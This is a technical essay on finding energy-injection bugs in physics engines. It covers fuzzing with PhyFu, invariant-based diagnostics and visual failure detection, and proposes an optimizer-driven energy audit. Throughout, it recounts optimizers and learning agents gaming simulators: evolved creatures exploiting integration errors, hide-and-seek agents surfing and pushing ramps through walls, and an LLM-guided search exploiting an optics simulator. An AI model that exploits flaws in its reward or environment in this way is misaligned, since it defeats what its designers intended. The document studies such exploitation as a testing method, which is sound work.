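Random initial states make poor tests because many are physically impossible. When Xiao and colleagues chose a robot arm's joint angles at random, over 70 percent of the poses were clearly invalid, for example with the palm inside a hard surface. The engine Brax simulated an arm with its palm below the floor without any warning. PhyFu avoids such states by collecting its starting points from a simulation:

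1. It starts from a state that a person has checked, usually the engine's default, and applies random forces. It saves the states that the machine passes through as seeds.
2. It ranks the unused seeds by their distance from the nearest seed that has already passed, and takes the most distant one first. The idea is that the neighbours of a harmless state are probably harmless too.
3. It simulates the chosen seed under random forces and records the final state.
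4. It changes the seed slightly and simulates the changed version under the same forces.
5. It uses the engine's gradients to adjust the change, over and over, so that the second simulation ends where the first one did.

PhyFu then applies two oracles. The backward oracle reports an error if the adjustments fail to bring the two final states together, as correct gradients should. The forward oracle reports an error if the final states nearly coincide while the initial states still clearly differ. It relies on the fact that in a deterministic, non-chaotic system without friction, only one initial state can lead to a given final state under given forces. This is not true with friction, because a block that starts further back and moves faster can come to rest at the same spot.

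Neither oracle requires a reference for the correct motion. Xiao and colleagues considered comparing engines with one another but rejected the idea. Engines model elastic materials differently, and implicit Euler damps motion that the symplectic rule preserves, so a disagreement wouldn't prove that either engine had a bug.

They tested four engines on two scenes each, with 10,000 inputs per setting. The table gives the number of inputs that triggered an error.

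| Engine | Errors with bouncing balls | Second scene | Errors in second scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brax (Google) | 1,183 | Robot arm | 475 |
| Nimble (Stanford) | 709 | Three-jointed robot batting balls | 833 |
| Taichi (Taichi Graphics) | 1,128 | Soft body that jumps | 455 |
| Warp (NVIDIA) | 427 | Chain of rods, like a snake | 732 |

They report a total of 5,932, although the eight counts add up to 5,942. The settings took between 1.5 and 104 hours each on one server, and 192 hours altogether.

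The total overstates how many faults PhyFu found, because one bug can produce hundreds of failing inputs. With help from the engines' developers, Xiao and colleagues had traced seven bugs when they published, and the developers had fixed two. Another 341 inputs showed no recognizable error pattern and may be false alarms. The oracles depend on tolerances that the team set by hand for each scene. By the team's classification, at least 3,300 of the failing inputs affected only the gradients, and an engineer looking for energy injection in the simulated motion can ignore those inputs.

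The bugs they describe were in very different parts of the software. Taichi's compiler translated the simulation correctly but mistranslated an instruction for unrolling loops when it generated the gradient code. Warp cached GPU programs in a way that sometimes left parameters with zero gradient. Brax checked for contact only at the end of each step, so it missed bodies that touched during the step. A user had independently reported poor training results from the same problem. Nimble applied the contact impulses twice when several bodies collided at once.

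The Nimble bug shows why testers want more than an energy check. Suppose one of the contacts is a ball that hits a wall at speed v and should rebound at speed e·v, where e is between 0 and 1. The correct impulse changes its velocity by (1 + e)·v. Doubling that impulse makes the ball leave at (1 + 2e)·v, which multiplies its kinetic energy by (1 + 2e)². A perfectly elastic ball (e = 1) leaves with nine times its original energy. If e is 0, the ball should stop but instead rebounds at speed v. The bug has then injected exactly as much energy as the impact should have removed, so the ball's energy is unchanged and U is zero. A test that compares the ball's rebound speed with the correct value catches both cases.

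### Uniqueness is not energy conservation

PhyFu's forward oracle doesn't measure energy, and some engines that gain energy pass it easily. In the earlier example of a spring under explicit Euler, the energy grew about 21,000-fold in ten seconds. Since the rule is linear, the gap between two simulated motions grows in the same way as the motion itself. The gap between two different initial states therefore grows by a factor of about 145, the square root of 21,000, so they can never reach the same final state and the oracle reports no error.

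Implicit Euler instead drains the spring's energy at the same rate, so after ten seconds two motions are about 145 times closer together than at the start. With tight enough limits on the initial states and loose enough ones on the final states, the oracle would report an error. For simple springs, then, the oracle detects lost energy better than added energy.

The weakness is in the oracle, so a tester could keep fuzzing with PhyFu's method of collecting valid states and check U instead. An energy oracle would also allow friction, because a positive U proves injection however much energy friction removes. The tester would still have to set the alarm threshold above the integrator's harmless energy swings.

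### Checks that name the broken law

Once a test fails, someone has to find the cause. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael built a diagnostic that identifies which physical relation has failed and, in some cases, which constant is wrong. It checks invariants, polynomial relations that a correct simulation satisfies. Some hold at every instant, such as cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, or the formula that gives a fingertip's position from the joint angles. Others require a quantity to stay constant during a motion, such as the energy of a machine without motors or friction.

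The first stage, screening, compares the suspect simulator with a trusted one. For each invariant, the program computes a residual, which measures how far the recorded motion departs from that invariant. For energy, the residual is the amount by which energy varies along a trajectory. A statistical test then checks whether the suspect's residuals are systematically larger than the trusted simulator's. If only the energy invariant fails, the sensors and the geometry are probably fine.

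The second stage, attribution, searches the suspect simulator's trajectories for the polynomial whose value changes least. It first removes polynomials that are constant for trivial reasons, such as multiples of cos²θ + sin²θ − 1. The remaining polynomial should be the energy of the machine that the simulator actually simulates, and its coefficients contain the masses and lengths. The program compares these coefficients with the correct formula, varying one constant at a time. If a link has mass 1.3 instead of 1.0, only varying that mass produces a fit. If the equations are missing a Coriolis term, no choice of constants fits, and the program reports this instead of naming the closest candidate.

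Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael inserted 15 faults into their own reimplementation of Acrobot and Reacher. Seven were wrong constants, two were missing terms, two were a different integrator or step, and four were errors in the reported observations. On noise-free data, screening detected all 15 faults, identified the right relations each time, and raised no alarms on two systems without faults. Attribution identified which constant was wrong in all seven cases. With a little measurement noise, screening still detected 12 of the 15 faults, but attribution identified only two of the seven constants. An engine's own output has no measurement noise, so this drop in accuracy matters less for testing engines than for testing real robots.

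A much simpler test also detected all 15 faults by starting the faulty and healthy systems from the same state and comparing their motion, but it couldn't identify the broken relation. The elaborate algebra doesn't seem essential for that either. When Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael applied a standard statistical test to the same residuals, it identified the right relations in 14 of the 15 cases. Anyone who can write down a machine's physical relations can therefore get most of the benefit without the algebra.

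To answer the objection that they had planted the faults themselves, the researchers compared 350 pairs of released versions of Gym, Gymnasium and MuJoCo's Python bindings across eleven environments. They gave both versions in each pair the same initial states and commands, and found no change in the physics. All 275 pairs of classic control problems matched bit for bit, and most MuJoCo pairs agreed to about 14 decimal places. In a chaotic double pendulum, only the first step could be compared fairly.

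Checking invariants can expose a fault that every release shares, which comparing releases cannot do. On Reacher, the residuals of two invariants of the same observation differed by nine orders of magnitude, which led to the discovery of the out-of-date fingertip position described earlier. All six installed configurations had this fault. On Acrobot, a 1 percent error in a link's length changed the motion by 1.6 rad/s, which a direct comparison showed immediately. The energy check missed this error at the default step because of integrator drift, but with a step of 0.05 s it found errors as small as 0.1 percent. Neither discovery changes any published benchmark score.

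Ordinary training is a poor way to detect such faults. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael gave learning policies extra reward based on an energy formula taken from a simulator with a wrong mass. Even when the mass was off by 100 percent, the policies learned about as fast as with the correct formula. This suggests that engineers shouldn't take successful training as evidence of correct physics, though it doesn't count against a search that rewards U directly.

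### Machines with motors and damping

The energy of a driven machine isn't constant, so the same diagnostic replaces conservation by a power balance:

dE/dt = τ·q̇ − q̇·D·q̇

Here τ stands for the motor torques, q̇ for the joint velocities and D for the damping coefficients. The first term is the power from the motors, and the second is the power lost to damping.

The balance is exact only in continuous time. Simulator logs give values only at the start and end of each step, so the tester has to estimate the work done in between. Using the power at the start of the step leaves an error proportional to h², while averaging the power at the start and end leaves an error proportional to h³. For a motor whose torque is constant during the step, this second estimate equals the impulse times the mean velocity, which is the definition of work used for U. The remaining error is a drift floor, and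 the tester can't detect any injection smaller than it.

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael tested both estimates on an Acrobot with damped joints and random torques, in 15 configurations that combined three damping settings with five step sizes from 1 to 20 ms. The program received only the states and torques and had to find the balance from them. With the averaged power, it found a clear balance in 14 configurations and recovered the damping coefficients to within 0.33 percent. With the power at the start of the step, it found a clear balance in only two configurations, and the damping coefficients it recovered were off by up to 96 percent.

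A balance that includes damping could uncover an injection that U misses. In the earlier example, a loss of 5 J hides an injection of 3 J. If dampers caused the loss and the injected energy grew with the square of the speed, as damping losses do, the recovered damping coefficient would be 40 percent of the specified one, and the tester would know that something was wrong.

The method doesn't yet extend to walking robots. Hopper and HalfCheetah, two standard simulated runners, have motors, damping and foot contacts, and the program correctly found no exact polynomial relation in their recorded observations. Walking robots therefore have neither a simple conservation proof nor a ready-made list of invariants.

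### Failures that people can see

Without an equation to check, testers often just watch the simulation. In *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how well this works. They collected 500 video clips of physics failures in games and 500 of normal behavior, and sorted the failures into 17 categories. Violations of gravity made up 40 percent of the failures, violations of Newton's laws 28.2 percent, impossible anatomy or posture 13.8 percent, and bodies passing through each other 13.2 percent.

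About a quarter of the failures could be energy injection. Objects accelerated upwards without a cause in 16 percent of the clips, began to spin rapidly in 5 percent, and sped up or slowed down without any force in 4.8 percent. But a clip doesn't show whether the fault lies in the physics engine or in the game that uses it. One example is a racing mechanic without a head, which is unlikely to be a physics error. The percentages also depend on what players find worth posting, so they can't show how often engines inject energy.

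Li and colleagues then tested whether software could tell the two sets of clips apart. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. The best detector used Google's Gemini model to rate how natural the motion looked. It reached 69.2 percent and missed more than a third of the failures. Detectors built to find unusual events in surveillance video scored between 50 and 58 percent.

Developers still rely heavily on visual inspection. In a survey of 32 practitioners, 84.4 percent said they relied on it at least sometimes, and 87.5 percent said physics failures were hard to see. Only 9.4 percent knew of specialized automated tools. Most respondents had at most two years' experience and few knew physics engines well, so specialists may do better.

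A tester with access to the engine's impulses can compute U for a walking robot as well as for a falling ball, which is better than only watching the simulation. A fuzzer that checked U would need one simulation per input, whereas PhyFu repeats the simulation for every gradient adjustment. Even so, PhyFu tested 10,000 bouncing-ball inputs in an hour and a half on its two fastest engines. The tester would have to work out the energy and impulse formulas for each engine, but could then reuse them for every robot. The inputs would still be random pushes over a few hundred steps at most, and advocates of policy search doubt that these are enough.

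## The case for letting an optimizer search for energy errors

A fuzzer pushes a robot at random, and most pushes just make it fall over. Suppose a fault adds energy only after ten particular commands in a row, and each random command has a one-in-ten chance of being right. Random testing will trigger the fault about once in ten billion attempts. If the reward rises a little with each right command, an optimizer can find the commands one at a time, in about a hundred attempts.

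Not every fault comes with such helpful hints. But optimizers have been finding faults in physics engines for more than 30 years, and this has usually annoyed the people running them.

### Accidental finds since 1994

Karl Sims evolved creatures made of rigid blocks on a parallel supercomputer. His program tested several hundred creatures at a time, kept those that swam, walked or jumped best, and made randomly altered copies of the instructions for their bodies and controllers. In his 1994 account, he warned that the creatures would inevitably find and exploit any bug that leaks energy, and even round-off errors. He called this a "lazy and often amusing" way to debug a physics model, though not necessarily the most practical one. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) is a video of the results that includes outtakes of creatures that cheated in unexpected ways.

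*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) describes two of the energy exploits. Some swimmers twitched small body parts so quickly that integration errors built up and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Some jumpers knocked the corners of two of their body parts together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. Sims is one of the paper's authors, so the account probably comes from him.

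According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator first used a simple Euler method. Sims's 1994 paper reports a Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method, which estimates its own error and shortens the time step when necessary. The two accounts are consistent if Sims changed the integrator after seeing the twitching.

If the first integrator was explicit Euler, the spring's growth factor of 1 + (hω)² per step explains why twitching worked, because the energy gain per step rises with the square of the frequency. At 60 steps per second, a limb that swings like a spring once a second gains about 1 percent in energy per step, while one that swings five times a second gains about 27 percent. Small parts have little inertia, so a muscle of a given strength can shake them faster.

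*Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey repeated Sims's work on ordinary PCs in 1999 and early 2000, using the commercial engine MathEngine. They typically evolved 300 creatures for 50 to 100 generations, with a time step of 0.05 s. Although they limited the forces on the joints, some creatures still moved too violently for the engine. Its constraint solver failed to converge, the integrator produced wrong velocities, and the body parts flew apart.

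MathEngine issued warnings when this was about to happen. Taylor and Massey counted each creature's warnings and stopped its simulation when the count passed a threshold. They also stopped the simulation if the creature showed signs of having already exploded, such as high velocities. A later version of MathEngine was much more stable, but they found weaknesses in every engine they tried. They expected all evolutionary systems of this kind to need similar checks.

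Lehman and colleagues also describe soft robots that Nick Cheney's team evolved from blocks of cells. To save computing time, the simulator used a longer time step for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps before the engine detected contact. The engine then pushed the cells out, which gave the robots enough energy to vibrate across the ground. The team increased the damping at the ground, set a minimum robot size, and changed the rule for the time step.

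A rough calculation shows why a long time step helped. Suppose a body of mass m hits the ground at speed v, and the engine models the contact as a spring of stiffness k that pushes only after the engine detects an overlap. With a time step of h, the body may by then have sunk as much as vh without slowing down. A real spring would have absorbed ½k(vh)² of energy over that distance. Even if the engine computes the rest of the bounce perfectly, the body leaves with that much extra energy, which is kh²/m times its original kinetic energy. Doubling the time step can therefore quadruple the gain.

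Robert Feldt's 1997 experiment helped turn such accidents into a method. He was evolving programs to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. Lehman and colleagues report that almost perfect programs appeared suspiciously early. These programs applied so much force that a number in the simulator overflowed, and the calculated force sometimes came out as zero. Under the scoring rule, zero force counted as no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

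Feldt (1998) wanted many versions of the same program that would fail on different inputs, and he tested 80 of them on 10,000 cases. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) then proposed evolving programs early in a project to learn which inputs are difficult and what effect each requirement has. Lehman and colleagues say this work later gained recognition as an early contribution to search-based software engineering.

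Optimizers still exploit simulators, including simulators that have nothing to do with mechanics. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) looked for arrangements of solar panels that would collect more energy over a day than a flat panel. A language model repeatedly rewrote a program that generates the arrangement, and an optics simulator calculated the yield. The first search found designs about four times as good as a flat panel, but some of their panels hovered in the air.

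A coding agent added a check that every panel connects to the ground. The next search produced stacked panels and slivers less than a millimetre wide. The simulator failed to register some of these as obstacles, so light passed through solid material and several panels collected the same light. After more repairs, the best design yielded about 2.3 times as much as a flat panel.

Only the slivers exploited a numerical error. The hovering panels broke no law of optics, and they hovered because the researchers had not required supports. Checking that no ray gives up more energy than it carries could have caught the slivers but not the panels. Checking for unexplained energy in mechanics has the same limitation, since it reveals errors in the energy balance but not designs that nobody could build.

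These stories show that optimizers have found faults across decades, engines and search methods. They don't show how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues chose theirs from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, and nobody counted the searches that exposed nothing.

A deliberate search could also find energy errors that these optimizers would miss, because they were all rewarded for something else, such as speed or height. If a fault makes a robot's wrist spin but doesn't help the robot walk, a reward for walking won't reinforce it, but a reward for unexplained energy would.

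### From accident to audit

Software testers already use optimizers deliberately. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) describes search-based software testing, in which a fitness function scores each test by how well it serves a goal such as finding faults, and a search algorithm alters the tests to raise the score. *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* (Formica, Fan and Menghi, 2022) combines fitness functions derived automatically from a system's requirements with ones that engineers write from experience. In an energy audit, the requirement is that the energy balance holds, and U measures how badly the engine violates it.

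Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to find failures. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes adaptive stress testing, in which an adversary learns to choose disturbances that make a system fail. One team applied the method to a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system to look for the most likely paths to a crash. Li and colleagues mention a framework in which a learning agent explores video games to uncover logical errors.

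Interconnects' *Using RL's exploitation to debug* proposes something similar for companies that build robots and self-driving cars. An adversary would choose the objects in a pile and the speed of a conveyor belt so that a robot drops things. A later update to the post says that a couple of companies were already doing this but didn't want it discussed publicly. Both this proposal and adaptive stress testing use the simulator to find faults in the controller, whereas an energy audit would look for faults in the simulator itself.

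As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a system that rewards a policy for producing unexplained energy. The closest work is the energy penalty of Chandra and colleagues. An audit would instead reward the energy mismatch that this penalty discourages. The procedure below combines published techniques with some connecting calculations, but nobody has yet shown that the whole procedure works.

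### Reward and discounting

In each physics step k, the policy's reward is the unexplained energy of that step:

r_k = E_(k+1) − E_k − W_k

Here E_k is the machine's energy at the start of the step and W_k is the work done on it during the step. When the rewards are summed over an episode (one run from start to finish), the intermediate energies cancel, and the total is U for the whole episode. If the engine adds a joule and later removes it, the net reward from those two changes is zero.

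Most reinforcement learning programs break this cancellation by discounting later rewards, usually by multiplying the reward at step k by γ^k, where γ is slightly less than 1. For example, the energy of the semi-implicit spring with 10 joules and hω = 0.1 can rise by about 1 joule over 16 steps and fall by the same amount over the next 16. If γ is 0.99, each fall counts about 15 percent less than the rise before it, so over a long episode the policy's total reward from this harmless fluctuation is about half a joule. The policy can increase that reward by making the spring swing harder. An audit should therefore use fixed-length episodes without discounting.

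If a machine flies apart, U can reach millions of joules, and one such episode can outweigh everything else the policy has learned. The numbers may also overflow, as they did in Feldt's simulator, and make the reward meaningless. The audit should end an episode when U passes a fixed cap or any value is no longer finite, so that the search doesn't spend the rest of its time making the explosion bigger. It should still save the recording, because the explosion is a genuine find.

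### Logging the work

A policy often issues one command for every ten or so physics steps, but the audit has to calculate the work at every physics step, using the impulse and mean velocity as defined earlier. Suppose a motor pushes with a constant 10 N on a heavy part that moves at 1 m/s. After 15 ms the part hits a stop, bounces, and moves back at the same speed for the last 5 ms before the next command. The motor does 0.15 J of work before the bounce and −0.05 J after it. A log with one entry per command would record no work, because the mean of the first and last velocities is zero, and the missing 0.1 J would look like an energy injection.

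The log also has to use the force that the engine actually applied. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among common simulator bugs a command limit that the simulator enforces but doesn't log. In an energy audit, this bug would create a large false reward. Suppose a robot is lowering a weight at 1 m/s. The policy requests 200 N of upward force, but the motor exerts only 100 N, its maximum. The weight loses 100 joules per second and the motor absorbs all of it, so U should be zero. If the log uses the requested force, the motor appears to absorb 200 joules per second, and the policy receives a reward of 100 joules per second for requesting more force than the motor can deliver.

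Motors that are unrealistic by design can also cause errors in the audit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) recounts an experiment in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. Some seekers climbed onto boxes and surfed on them to the hiders' shelter, because the model let an agent push itself along whether or not it was touching the ground. That push does work on the agent and the box, so it belongs in W. If the audit counts only joint motors, it will report surfing as an energy injection, even though the engine is doing what the model specifies.

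The hiders found a different exploit. They pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, and it went through the wall and out of the play area. This was a contact error, but U would detect it only if the engine also added energy while pushing the ramp through.

### Returning to the start

Taylor and Massey rewarded their creatures for the distance they moved. Many gave one push and coasted to a halt, and others started out folded up and then unfolded, which moved their centre of mass without taking them anywhere. To keep a policy from ending its episode at the top of a harmless energy swing, the audit can subtract a penalty that depends on how far the machine ends from its starting state:

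score = U − λ·d

Here d is the distance between the first and last states, and λ is the penalty per unit of distance. For a walking robot, d should leave out the horizontal position.

If the engine has a storage function S, the earlier bound on U (the change in E − S) shows how large the penalty λ has to be. If E − S changes by at most L joules per unit of distance, then U is at most L·d over a distance d, and no policy can score above zero when λ is at least L. For the semi-implicit spring with a mass of 1 kg, ω = 10 rad/s, h = 0.01 s and about 10 joules of energy, L is about 0.22 joules per m/s, with distance measured on the plot of ωx against v, so a penalty of 1 joule per m/s would be ample.

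For most engines, nobody knows S or whether one exists. The tester can roughly estimate L by running the machine with its motors off and comparing changes in energy with changes in state. If λ is too small, the search is rewarded for harmless fluctuations, but if λ is too large, the search has trouble getting started because standing still scores zero and almost any movement scores less.

Optimizers readily lower a penalty by suppressing motion. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) describes a video model trained to show objects moving with constant acceleration. When the reward measured only deviation from constant acceleration, the model improved its score mainly by making the objects hardly move. To discourage this, an energy audit could start with no penalty, so that the policy can explore, and then gradually raise the penalty weight λ.

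The policy must bring the robot back to its starting state with the robot's own motors, and the energy accounting must include their work. A software reset can lift a fallen robot without the motors doing any work. Han (2026) sets a similar requirement in *Does the Universe Have Bugs?*, which proposes a search for loopholes in the laws of real physics and counts whatever resets the apparatus among the resources used.

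Taylor and Massey noticed that however long they watched a creature, they couldn't be sure it would continue to behave the same way. An energy gain that the optimizer finds therefore still has to pass the repeated-cycle test described earlier.

### Limits on the search

A search with no limits will report failures that no user would encounter. The policy's commands should stay within the force and speed limits of the real motors, and the policy shouldn't be able to change the motors' settings. A motor that tracks a target position behaves like a spring, with a stiffness K that the user sets. Under the semi-implicit rule, it passes the stability limit of hω = 2 when K exceeds 4I/h², where I is the inertia of the part and h is the time step. With a 2 ms step, a finger segment with an inertia of 10⁻⁵ kg·m² reaches this limit at only 10 newton-metres per radian. If the policy could raise K, the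 search would soon find this instability and might never find any other error.

The starting states matter because they may contain hidden energy. Some of Sims's walkers evolved into tall towers that gained speed by falling over. U doesn't reward this, because E includes the energy due to height. But if two parts overlap at the start, the engine will push them apart, and U will jump. Sims ran a short simulation to separate overlapping parts and discarded creatures whose parts stayed stuck together. An audit can do the same, or collect its starting states from a valid simulation, as PhyFu does.

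Many robot benchmarks end an episode when the robot falls. An audit should drop this rule, because the engine may have faults in postures the rule excludes. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed the rule from a humanoid walking task. The search found a gait nobody had expected to be possible, in which the humanoid dropped to the ground at once and pushed itself forward with its hips, almost without using its feet.

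According to *Physical AI*, the time step, the collision shapes, the solver's tolerance and the softness of its constraints determine which artifacts an optimizer can find. An audit should use the values the engine's users rely on and keep them fixed during each search. If the policy can influence any of them, it may do what Cheney's robots did and choose the least accurate simulation available. To check other settings, testers can run a separate search for each one.

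### The noise floor

Before the search, the tester needs to know how large U gets when nothing is wrong. The simplest way is to run the machine with its motors off for a full episode from many starting states. Friction and damping should also be off, since they would lower U and hide the engine's own fluctuations. The runs should cover a range of energies, because a 5 percent fluctuation is 0.5 joules in a machine with 10 joules of energy but 50 joules in one with 1,000. If U keeps rising in any of these runs, the tester has found a fault without training a policy.

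Runs without motors can't reveal mistakes in calculating work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends trying simple scripted policies, including ones that do nothing or act at random, before training a neural one. If these policies produce impossible results, the environment is wrong. In an energy audit, steadily rising rewards from a random policy mean that the engine or the log has an error. The tester can also plant a known fault in the engine to check that the search can find it.

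Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael rejected a fixed error threshold for their diagnostic because measurement noise raises the error even in a healthy system. They also warn that segments of a single run aren't independent, so treating them as separate samples produces too many false alarms. Comparing whole runs avoids this.

An audit could compare each run the search finds with 99 reference runs of similar energy and length. If the run is no different from them, it has a 1 in 100 chance of having the highest U. But the search keeps the best of many policies. With 300 candidates in each of 100 generations, it tries up to 30,000, and about 300 of them would pass this test by luck. The tester therefore has to rerun the chosen policy from new starting states and judge it only on those runs.

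### Choosing an optimizer

Evolution strategies are the easiest to apply, because they need only the score of each episode. They add random changes to the policy's parameters, run an episode with each changed version, and move the parameters towards the versions that scored well:

θ_new = θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ score(θ + σε_i) · ε_i

Here θ stands for the parameters, ε_i for the random changes, σ for their size, n for the number of episodes and α for the step length. The engine can be a closed program, and the episodes can run in parallel.

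Reinforcement learning also uses the reward from each step, which helps identify the commands that caused a gain. Its policies respond to the machine's current state, so they can correct small deviations and keep a cycle going, while a fixed sequence of commands tends to drift out of sync with the machine. But a fixed sequence is easier to replay and shorten, so a tester might start with evolution strategies on short sequences and use reinforcement learning for longer cycles.

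Some engines can also calculate the gradient of U with respect to each command. Gradients can make a search much faster while the motion is smooth, but they are unreliable at contacts. Suppose a fault adds 5 joules when a limb hits the floor within half a degree of a 30-degree angle, and nothing otherwise. At 28 degrees, a tiny change in angle doesn't change U, so the gradient is zero and an optimizer that follows it stays at 28 degrees. An evolution strategy that varies the angle around 28 degrees with a standard deviation of 2 degrees triggers the fault in about 12 percent of its trials, and the update moves the angle towards 30 degrees.

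*Dojo* (2022) describes an engine that provides smooth gradients through contact. These should help a search handle ordinary impacts, but not a bug that smoothing doesn't cover, such as a missed collision. The gradients also come from the software under test, so a gradient bug like those that Xiao and colleagues found could steer the search away from the fault. U should come from an ordinary forward simulation, whatever method generates the commands.

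Evolution strategies can also miss a narrow fault. If the search in the last example starts at 20 degrees, only about one trial in a million triggers the fault. Engineers could then guide the search closer by adding a small reward for deep overlaps or for a solver that stops before converging. Taylor and Massey used warning counts to abandon creatures that were about to explode, and an audit could reward those same warnings. Formica and colleagues' combined scores are a precedent for adding such rewards. The added rewards should only guide the search, and the tester should judge each find by U alone.

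The computing time looks manageable for simple machines. Taylor and Massey's typical run took 4 to 8 hours on a single PC of the time. A search of the same size today might run 30,000 episodes of 10 simulated seconds each, or 300 million steps with a 1 ms time step. At the 243,000 steps per second that MuJoCo reached on the five-link chain in 2015, this would take about 20 minutes. Contacts and larger robots would slow it down, and reinforcement learning may need far more episodes.

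### Finding more than one fault

Once an optimizer finds a fault that adds 2,000 joules, it gains nothing by looking for one that adds 2. The direct remedy is to repair the engine and search again. Brenner and colleagues did this with their optics simulator. A coding agent and a human expert inspected the best designs, and the agent changed the simulator or the scoring rule before the next search. Each repair can expose another problem. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms that put all the atoms at the same point. When the physicists corrected their energy model, the next search exploited a different gap in it, and they gave up on the collaboration.

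Repairing an engine can take weeks. Until the known fault is fixed, the audit can end an episode as soon as the fault occurs, so that the policy receives no further reward from it. This requires a reliable way to recognize the fault. A rule that is too broad, such as ending the episode at any deep overlap, would also hide other faults.

Quality-diversity algorithms look for many different solutions in a single search. One of them, MAP-Elites, divides behavior into cells by a few measured features and keeps the best solution in each cell. For an energy audit, the features could be which parts are touching when U rises, how much of the time they touch, and the top joint speed. The search would then keep both a policy that gains 2 joules at the wrist and one that gains 2,000 joules at the feet, because they would be in different cells.

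The archive's cells shouldn't be too small. Contacts in a physics engine magnify tiny differences, so a search that rewards every small variation could fill its archive with copies of the same fault. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar problem with an agent that played a Pokémon game and received a reward for every new screen it saw. The agent stayed near animated water and flowers, which kept producing slightly different screens, instead of exploring the map. The programmer solved the problem by requiring larger differences between screens.

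### Reducing a find to a small test

A successful search produces a policy that may have thousands of parameters and a recording that may contain thousands of steps. An engineer can't debug an engine from that. The tester can reduce the find to something smaller:

1. Save the complete starting state and every command, then replay the episode without the policy. The replay should give exactly the same U. In MuJoCo, the saved state has to include the contact solver's initial guess. Zhou and colleagues' tool, SimuGuard, replays recorded episodes bit for bit.
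2. Find the steps in which U rises. The false contact that launched the can, for example, multiplied its kinetic energy by about 12,100 in one step. For a jump like this, the tester can start the replay just before it and discard everything else.
3. Remove bodies, joints and motors one at a time, and keep each removal if the energy gain remains.
4. Replace the remaining commands with constant forces and round the numbers, as long as the gain survives.
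5. Measure the energy before and after each part of the update, to see whether the error arises in the contact solver, in the velocity update or when the bodies move.

Removing a part can change the whole motion, especially when there are many contacts, but such changes have little time to grow if the replay starts only a few steps before the jump. A case where the gain builds up slowly over a cycle is harder to reduce, because no single step contains the error. The tester has to keep at least one complete cycle and check after each removal that U still grows when the cycle repeats.

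If the reduction succeeds, the engine's developers get a small scene with a known energy balance. They can add it to their direct tests and run it after every change to the code, without the policy that found it.

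## Whether a conservative integrator leaves a policy anything to extract

For one moving body, a short calculation covers every possible policy. Let the body have unit mass and potential energy V(x), and let the motor's force f take any value at each step. The semi-implicit rule gives

v_new = v + h·(f − V′(x))
x_new = x + h·v_new

The kinetic energy changes by the total impulse times the mean velocity. Subtracting the motor's work, hf·(v + v_new)/2, leaves the unexplained energy of the step:

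U_step = V(x_new) − V(x) − h·V′(x)·(v + v_new)/2

The motor's force no longer appears. It can affect U only by changing where the body goes and how fast.

### The trapezoid identity

The trapezoid rule estimates the area under a curve by joining two of its points with a straight line. Applied to V′, it says that the potential energy changes over a step by the mean of V′ at the two ends times the distance h·v_new. The error of this estimate is −V‴·(h·v_new)³/12, where V‴ is the third derivative of V at some point between the two positions. Put this into U_step, add up the steps, and most of the terms cancel in pairs:

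U = ½h·[V′(x)·v at the end − V′(x)·v at the start] − Σ V‴·(hv)³/12

In each term of the sum, v is the velocity at which the body moves during that step. The bracket is zero whenever the body returns to its starting state, so a repeatable gain can come only from the sum.

For a linear spring, V‴ is zero, so the sum is zero and no sequence of motor commands gives a repeatable energy gain at any step length. This holds even above the stability limit of hω = 2, where the spring's energy can grow without bound. A motor that then returns the spring to its starting state has absorbed exactly as much energy as it supplied. The same is true of a ball under constant gravity, and of any number of masses on a line joined by linear springs. This is the strongest result that supporters of proof can claim for the semi-implicit rule, because it covers a machine with motors, which the theorem on modified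 energy does not.

### A pendulum that gains energy

Other potentials leave something in the sum. For small steps it is close to an integral along the path:

U per cycle ≈ −(h²/12)·∮ V‴(x)·v² dx

Without a motor, a swinging body passes each point at the same speed in both directions, so the integrator's energy errors in the two directions cancel. Backward error analysis shows that they also cancel at higher orders, but it assumes that a single energy function determines the motion. A motor breaks that assumption and can make the two speeds differ, so the errors may not cancel.

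Take a 1 kg pendulum on a light 1 m rod, with h = 0.01 s. Its inertia is 1 kg·m², so the identity applies with the angle in place of x. A motor drives it from the bottom to the top at 10 rad/s and back down the same side at 1 rad/s. Here V‴ is −9.81·sin θ, and each half-turn contributes h²·9.81·v²/6:

Going up: 0.01² × 9.81 × 10²/6 = 0.01635 J
Going down: −0.01² × 9.81 × 1²/6 = −0.00016 J

The engine adds about 0.016 J per cycle when the pendulum climbs fast and descends slowly. During the climb, the engine samples gravity's torque at widely spaced angles and removes slightly too little energy. During the descent, it returns almost exactly the right amount. Reversing the speeds turns the gain into an equal loss, and a pendulum that rotates full circle at constant speed gains nothing.

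Lifting the mass takes 19.6 J, so the gain is 0.08 percent of the energy that passes through the motor. The cycle takes about 3.5 seconds, so the average power is 5 milliwatts. With a top speed of 10 rad/s, the average power is highest, at 13 milliwatts, when the mass comes down at 5 rad/s. The gain also depends on a very strong motor, because going from −1 to 10 rad/s in one step takes 1,100 newton-metres. A weaker motor would need more of the swing to change speed and would usually gain less.

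Chandra and colleagues attribute the jitter of trained robot arms to neural networks exploiting integration errors. The identity provides little support for this explanation when forces are smooth, because a jittering joint moves only a short distance per step and the error depends on the cube of that distance.

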